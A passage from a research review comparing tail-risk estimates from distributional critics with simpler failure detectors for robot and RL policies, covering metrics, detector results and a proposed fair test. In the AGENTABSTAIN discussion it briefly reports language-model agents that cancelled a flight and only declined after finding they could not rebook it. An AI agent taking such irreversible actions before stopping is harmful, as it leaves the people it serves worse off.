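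In simulated hedging, the method usually did better than a plain quantile critic. At an annual volatility of 50%, agents trained to improve their 1% quantile reached −12.66 with the curve and −14.47 without it. At the 5% level, the difference was smaller (−9.51 against −9.86). The plain critic was slightly better at volatilities of 10% and 40%.

Malekzadeh and colleagues conclude that the method predicts extreme quantiles more precisely. But they measured the trained agents' profits and did not count how often those profits fell below the predicted quantiles. They used a simulator, so they could have run this check as many times as they liked.

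### Responding to an alarm on a trading desk

A hedging agent that stops trading still holds its options but loses its protection against further price moves. In Cherrat and colleagues' simulation with a 1% trading cost, a trader who never hedged averaged −10.45% of the share price over the worst 10% of outcomes (the 10% CVaR), compared with −5.98% for delta hedging. Over the worst half of outcomes, never hedging was slightly better, at −4.59% compared with −4.96%, because it saved the trading costs. Whether stopping or delta hedging is the safer fallback therefore depends on which losses the bank most wants to avoid.

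Delta hedging is an obvious fallback for the market-maker agent, but it would be difficult to know when to switch to it. In volatile falling markets, where an alarm would be most likely to sound, the agent's average tail loss was 184.0, compared with 201.9 for delta hedging. A monitor that correctly detected danger in those markets could therefore make the result worse by switching, although the same switch would have helped in volatile rising markets.

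Chen and colleagues did not test such a handover, but their setup would allow it. For each alarm, an engineer could replay the recorded prices from that date twice, once with the agent still in control and once with delta hedging, starting from the same positions. The difference between the two results would show how much the handover gained or lost, including when the alarm came before a market recovery.

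## Do tail estimates beat simpler warning signals?

Engineers can build a failure alarm for a robot without a distributional critic. Most of the recent failure detectors for robots use other signals, and many of the policies they monitor were trained by imitating people and have no critic. A tail estimate is worth the extra work only if it detects failures that the other signals miss, or detects failures sooner than they do.

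### The rivals

A scalar value estimate predicts the mean return or, if the only reward is for success, the probability of success. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* trains one by bootstrapping on recorded attempts, with the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) as the last target. A scalar estimate can't distinguish states with the same mean return but different tails. It may also be uninformative early in a task. *V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) trained one for a robot arm and used it to guide a search through simulated actions. Near the start of a task, it often gave similarly small values to many alternatives. This may be partly because discounting made the training targets small when success was far away. A distributional critic trained on the same reward would probably have the same problem.

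A novelty detector measures how much the current input differs from earlier ones. It can be trained without examples of failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained theirs only on successful runs in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* One common method uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to reproduce its outputs on successful runs. Their outputs usually differ on unfamiliar inputs. The detector can miss a robot dropping a cup in a familiar kitchen, and it can raise a false alarm over a new tablecloth that doesn't affect the policy's performance.

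Many robot policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. The monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* measures action inconsistency, which is how much these plans change over time. It would miss a robot that consistently reaches for the wrong object, so a vision-language model separately checks whether the task is progressing. The combined system detects failures as they occur and doesn't aim to predict them. Uncertainty about actions can also be harmless. If people opened and closed an empty gripper at random while moving it, a policy trained on their movements will be uncertain about the gripper at moments when it doesn't matter.

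A classifier learns from failed and successful attempts, so somebody has to collect failures, and it may miss kinds of failure that are absent from the data. The label usually covers a whole attempt, although most of a failed attempt may look normal. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, therefore trained a network to find the most suspicious moment in each attempt by itself and to score that moment higher in failed attempts than in successful ones.

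A probe is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations. Most probes, including the one by Park and colleagues, also train on labelled failures. A probe needs access to these activations, which a commercial supplier may not give, and it can't detect a danger that leaves no trace in them, such as an object outside the camera's view.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that scores available more easily, earlier and more often tend to be less informative about the task. Signals that the policy already computes are the easiest to get, but they describe the policy and only indirectly reflect the task's progress. Reward ties a critic more closely to the task, but this helps only if the critic's predictions are accurate.

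### What to measure

AUROC is the most common measure for comparing detectors, but the detector with the higher AUROC can be the worse alarm. Suppose two monitors score 100 successful trips and 10 failed ones for risk. Monitor A scores all ten failures as riskier than 80 of the successes but less risky than the other 20. Monitor B scores five failures as riskier than every success, and the other five as riskier than only 50 of them. A has the higher AUROC (0.80 versus 0.75), but B can catch five failures with no false alarms, while A must flag 20 successful trips before it catches any.

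| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Failures caught at 5% false alarms | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Failures caught at 25% false alarms | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

B is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate 5% false alarms. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, including ones nobody would accept. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by counting only false-alarm rates up to 40%, but A and B would still tie at 50% on that measure. Reporting the share of failures missed at the false-alarm rate the operator will use is safer.

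Warning time needs to be measured separately from accuracy. Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected early only if the alarm comes no later than the moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines accuracy and timing in one score. It averages the share of successes that trigger no alarm with a credit for each detected failure. The credit falls from 1 for an alarm at the start to 0 for an alarm at the end. A monitor that flags every attempt immediately scores 0.5, as does one that identifies every failure perfectly but only at the last step. Neither would be useful, and the score alone doesn't show whether the problem is false alarms or late warnings.

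Failed attempts often run until a time limit, while successful ones stop when the task is done. A score that accumulates over time can look accurate just because failures last longer. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* avoids this by comparing attempts at a task only up to the length of the shortest one.

The natural measure for abstention is the failure rate among the decisions the agent still makes, plotted against the share it declines. Suppose 30 of 1,000 deliveries would fail, and the robot declines the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 18 of those would have failed, 12 failures remain among 900 deliveries, a rate of 1.3%. Declining 100 deliveries at random would leave the rate at about 3%.

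The test also has to penalise unnecessary stops. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for language-model agents with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and refuse or ask in the other. It gets credit only for handling both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best of the 17 models tested, all available by May 2026, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that they couldn't rebook it, and only then declined to continue. In these tests, the models decided for themselves when to stop, without a return distribution.

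### How well recent robot detectors work

FIPER, the detector in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only if both a novelty score and the randomness of the policy's proposed actions are high. The table gives averages over three simulated and two real tasks, including attempts in which the researchers changed the objects or their positions. Alarm times are fractions of an attempt's maximum length.

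| Rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, threshold varies over time | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first row had the best combined score for accuracy and timing, but it would be hard to live with. If 3% of attempts fail, the share of alarms followed by a failure is

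(0.03 × 0.91) / (0.03 × 0.91 + 0.97 × 0.35) ≈ 7%.

*SentryVLA* (2026) also found that combining signals helped. For one of its two policies, an action score combined with an anomaly score for the policy's internal state separated successes from failures best.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) studied policies that turn random noise into an action through a series of small adjustments. They fine-tuned two copies of the policy and measured how differently the copies would adjust the same noisy action, which applies ensemble disagreement to the policy instead of a critic. This method had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged) of 72%, compared with 64% for the best rival, a novelty detector.

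The method flagged 19% of successes, and the rival flagged 42%. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that the method caught about 63% of failures and the rival about 70%. The method's higher balanced accuracy therefore came entirely from fewer false alarms. An operator can't tell from these averages which method would catch more failures at the same false-alarm rate.

Park and colleagues compared more kinds of signal, both on tasks used to train the detectors and on new ones. The table gives balanced accuracies for one policy in simulation. Random guessing would score 50%.

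| Detector | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty (distance from earlier activations) | 67% | 51% |
| Action inconsistency | 67% | 62% |
| Earlier classifier | 82% | 78% |
| Park and colleagues' classifier | 85% | 83% |

Labelled failures seem to help a great deal here, but classifiers trained on them don't always beat novelty detectors. On new kitchen tasks with a real robot, another novelty detector reached 84%, while one version of the earlier classifier reached 60%.

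Podolinsky and colleagues trained their probe only on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, because they suspected that later steps would teach it to recognise failures that had already happened. A language model labelled the failure times from video. On simulated tasks that required a new skill, the probe scored 39% for early detection (area under the curve up to 40% false alarms), compared with 30% for the strongest earlier method that learns from activations. But a monitor that flagged attempts at random from the start would score 20%. On new tasks with a real robot, the probe scored 26%, only a little better than random flagging. One detector based on distances between activations fell from 71% on familiar skills to 16% on new ones.

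They also set the threshold to limit both false alarms and late or missed detections. In 4 to 7 of 14 runs, the calibration data could not support both limits, so the method gave no threshold. In the remaining runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the chosen limit. A standard conformal threshold met its limit in at most 21% of runs, but it had to give a threshold in all 14, so part of the gap may come from the first method leaving out the hardest runs.

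The scalar estimate in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* also did well. On new tasks with a real robot arm, training the network towards the next prediction, instead of towards the final outcome at every step, lowered the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) from 0.288 to 0.215. Half of these attempts failed, so always predicting 50% would score 0.25, better than the network trained on final outcomes. Training towards the next prediction also raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.68.

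Better probabilities didn't always mean better ranking. With a different policy, the new training method improved the Brier score on new tasks from 0.162 to 0.100 but lowered AUROC from 0.68 to 0.64. In that case, an operator who needs a probability would prefer the new method, but one who only wants to inspect the most suspicious attempts might not.

Römer, Park, Podolinsky and their colleagues did not compare their detectors with the tail of a distributional critic, and neither did the papers on FIPER and temporal-difference calibration, so the robot results don't show that tail estimates are worse. One reason for the gap is that a policy trained by imitation has no critic, and one would have to be trained on recorded outcomes, as Amin and colleagues did for π\*0.6. The closest comparison remains the intensive-care study, where learning a distribution added only 0.02 to the AUROC once both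 critics had the conservative penalty. But the simpler detectors now have measured error rates on real robots, which a tail alarm would have to beat.

### A higher mean with more disasters

A value estimate can also help choose among possible futures, and one such experiment shows why the mean return is a poor test of safety. In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) tested agents with fixed policies in Craftax, an open-world survival game. Every 50 steps, they saved the game and let the agent play seven continuations of 20 steps each. They scored each continuation by the rewards it collected plus the estimated value of its final state, then resumed the game from the end of the best one.

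| | No branching | Branching |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 870 | 2,656 |
| Mean return | 32.72 | 34.38 |
| Standard deviation | 8.08 | 9.49 |
| Returns below the no-branching mean | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| Returns below half that mean | 3.0% | 6.1% |

Ordinary bad episodes became rarer, but the rate of catastrophic ones doubled. The 95% interval for that increase is 1.7 to 4.6 percentage points, but the calculation treats episodes as independent even though many came from the same run. The two groups also contained different mixtures of runs, and Admoni and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Showing that branching caused the extra catastrophic episodes would take a matched experiment.

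One possible cause is that the value estimate is the same for two final states with the same mean, even if the agent is far more likely to die soon in one of them. A distributional critic could compare their CVaRs instead, but the study didn't include this comparison. The gain in the mean also came mostly from luck. In 85% of decisions, all seven continuations began with the same action, so the method was mainly choosing among random outcomes of that action, which a robot on a real pavement can't do.

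Another part of the study suggests a simpler alternative to a distributional critic. Admoni and colleagues trained a linear model to predict, from the current observation, how far the best of the seven continuations would exceed their average. The 30% of states with the highest predictions accounted for 68% of the total excess. The same method could predict how far the worst continuation falls below the average, which would provide a lower-tail warning learned from replayed outcomes, without bootstrapping. Rare failures would require many more continuations, because a crash with a 3% probability would appear in a set of seven only about one time in five.

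### A fair head-to-head test

A fair test could use one frozen policy in a simulator that can save and restore states. Failure should mean a specific event, such as a collision, because defining it as a low return would favour monitors that predict returns.

All monitors that learn from outcomes should train on the same episodes and receive the same inputs. Otherwise a probe that reads camera features might outperform a critic that reads only positions because it has better inputs, and the comparison would reveal little about the value of tail estimates. Researchers should compare the tail estimate with novelty, action inconsistency and a classifier trained directly on failures. They must also compare it with the distributional critic's own mean and with a scalar critic that has a similar network and the same training data. Adding an alarm based only on elapsed time would show how much of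 each result elapsed time explains. Researchers should choose the CVaR level before they see the test data and repeat the training with several random seeds.

The comparison should also use two kinds of task. In the first, the only reward should be a fixed penalty for failure, without discounting. The tail then adds no information beyond an exact mean, so any advantage of tail estimates over the critic's own mean would have to come from errors in the estimates. The second kind should contain states with equal means and different tails, such as a street where the robot often loses a cheap parcel and another where it has a small chance of a serious crash. If the advantage comes from tail information, it should appear mainly in the second kind of task.

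During the test, the monitors should record their scores without acting on them. The researchers set each monitor's threshold using separate successful episodes, aiming for false alarms in 5% of successes, and then report the actual rate. An alarm counts only if it leaves enough time for the fallback to work, say two seconds before a collision. The main result is the share of failures caught in time.

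Such a test needs many failures. Suppose the tail alarm catches 60% of failures and the mean alarm catches 50%, including 15% that only the tail alarm catches and 5% that only the mean alarm catches. A standard paired test would need about 155 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 3% of episodes fail, collecting that many failures would take about 5,200 episodes.

A tail alarm that performs worse in this comparison could still be useful if it catches failures the others miss. To test this, researchers can fit one model that predicts failure from all the simpler signals and another that also uses the tail estimate, then compare them on new episodes. They should also repeat the test on new tasks and slippery floors without resetting any thresholds, since several of the robot detectors lost much of their accuracy on new tasks.

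The last step is to test whether switching to the fallback at an alarm helps. At each alarm, the simulator restores the state and plays it forward many times, with the original policy in half of the runs and the fallback in the other half. The difference in outcomes shows how much harm the switch prevents or causes, including at alarms that no disaster would have followed. The researchers should compare the share of runs with a disaster as well as the mean return, because a better mean can come with more disasters, as it did in Craftax.
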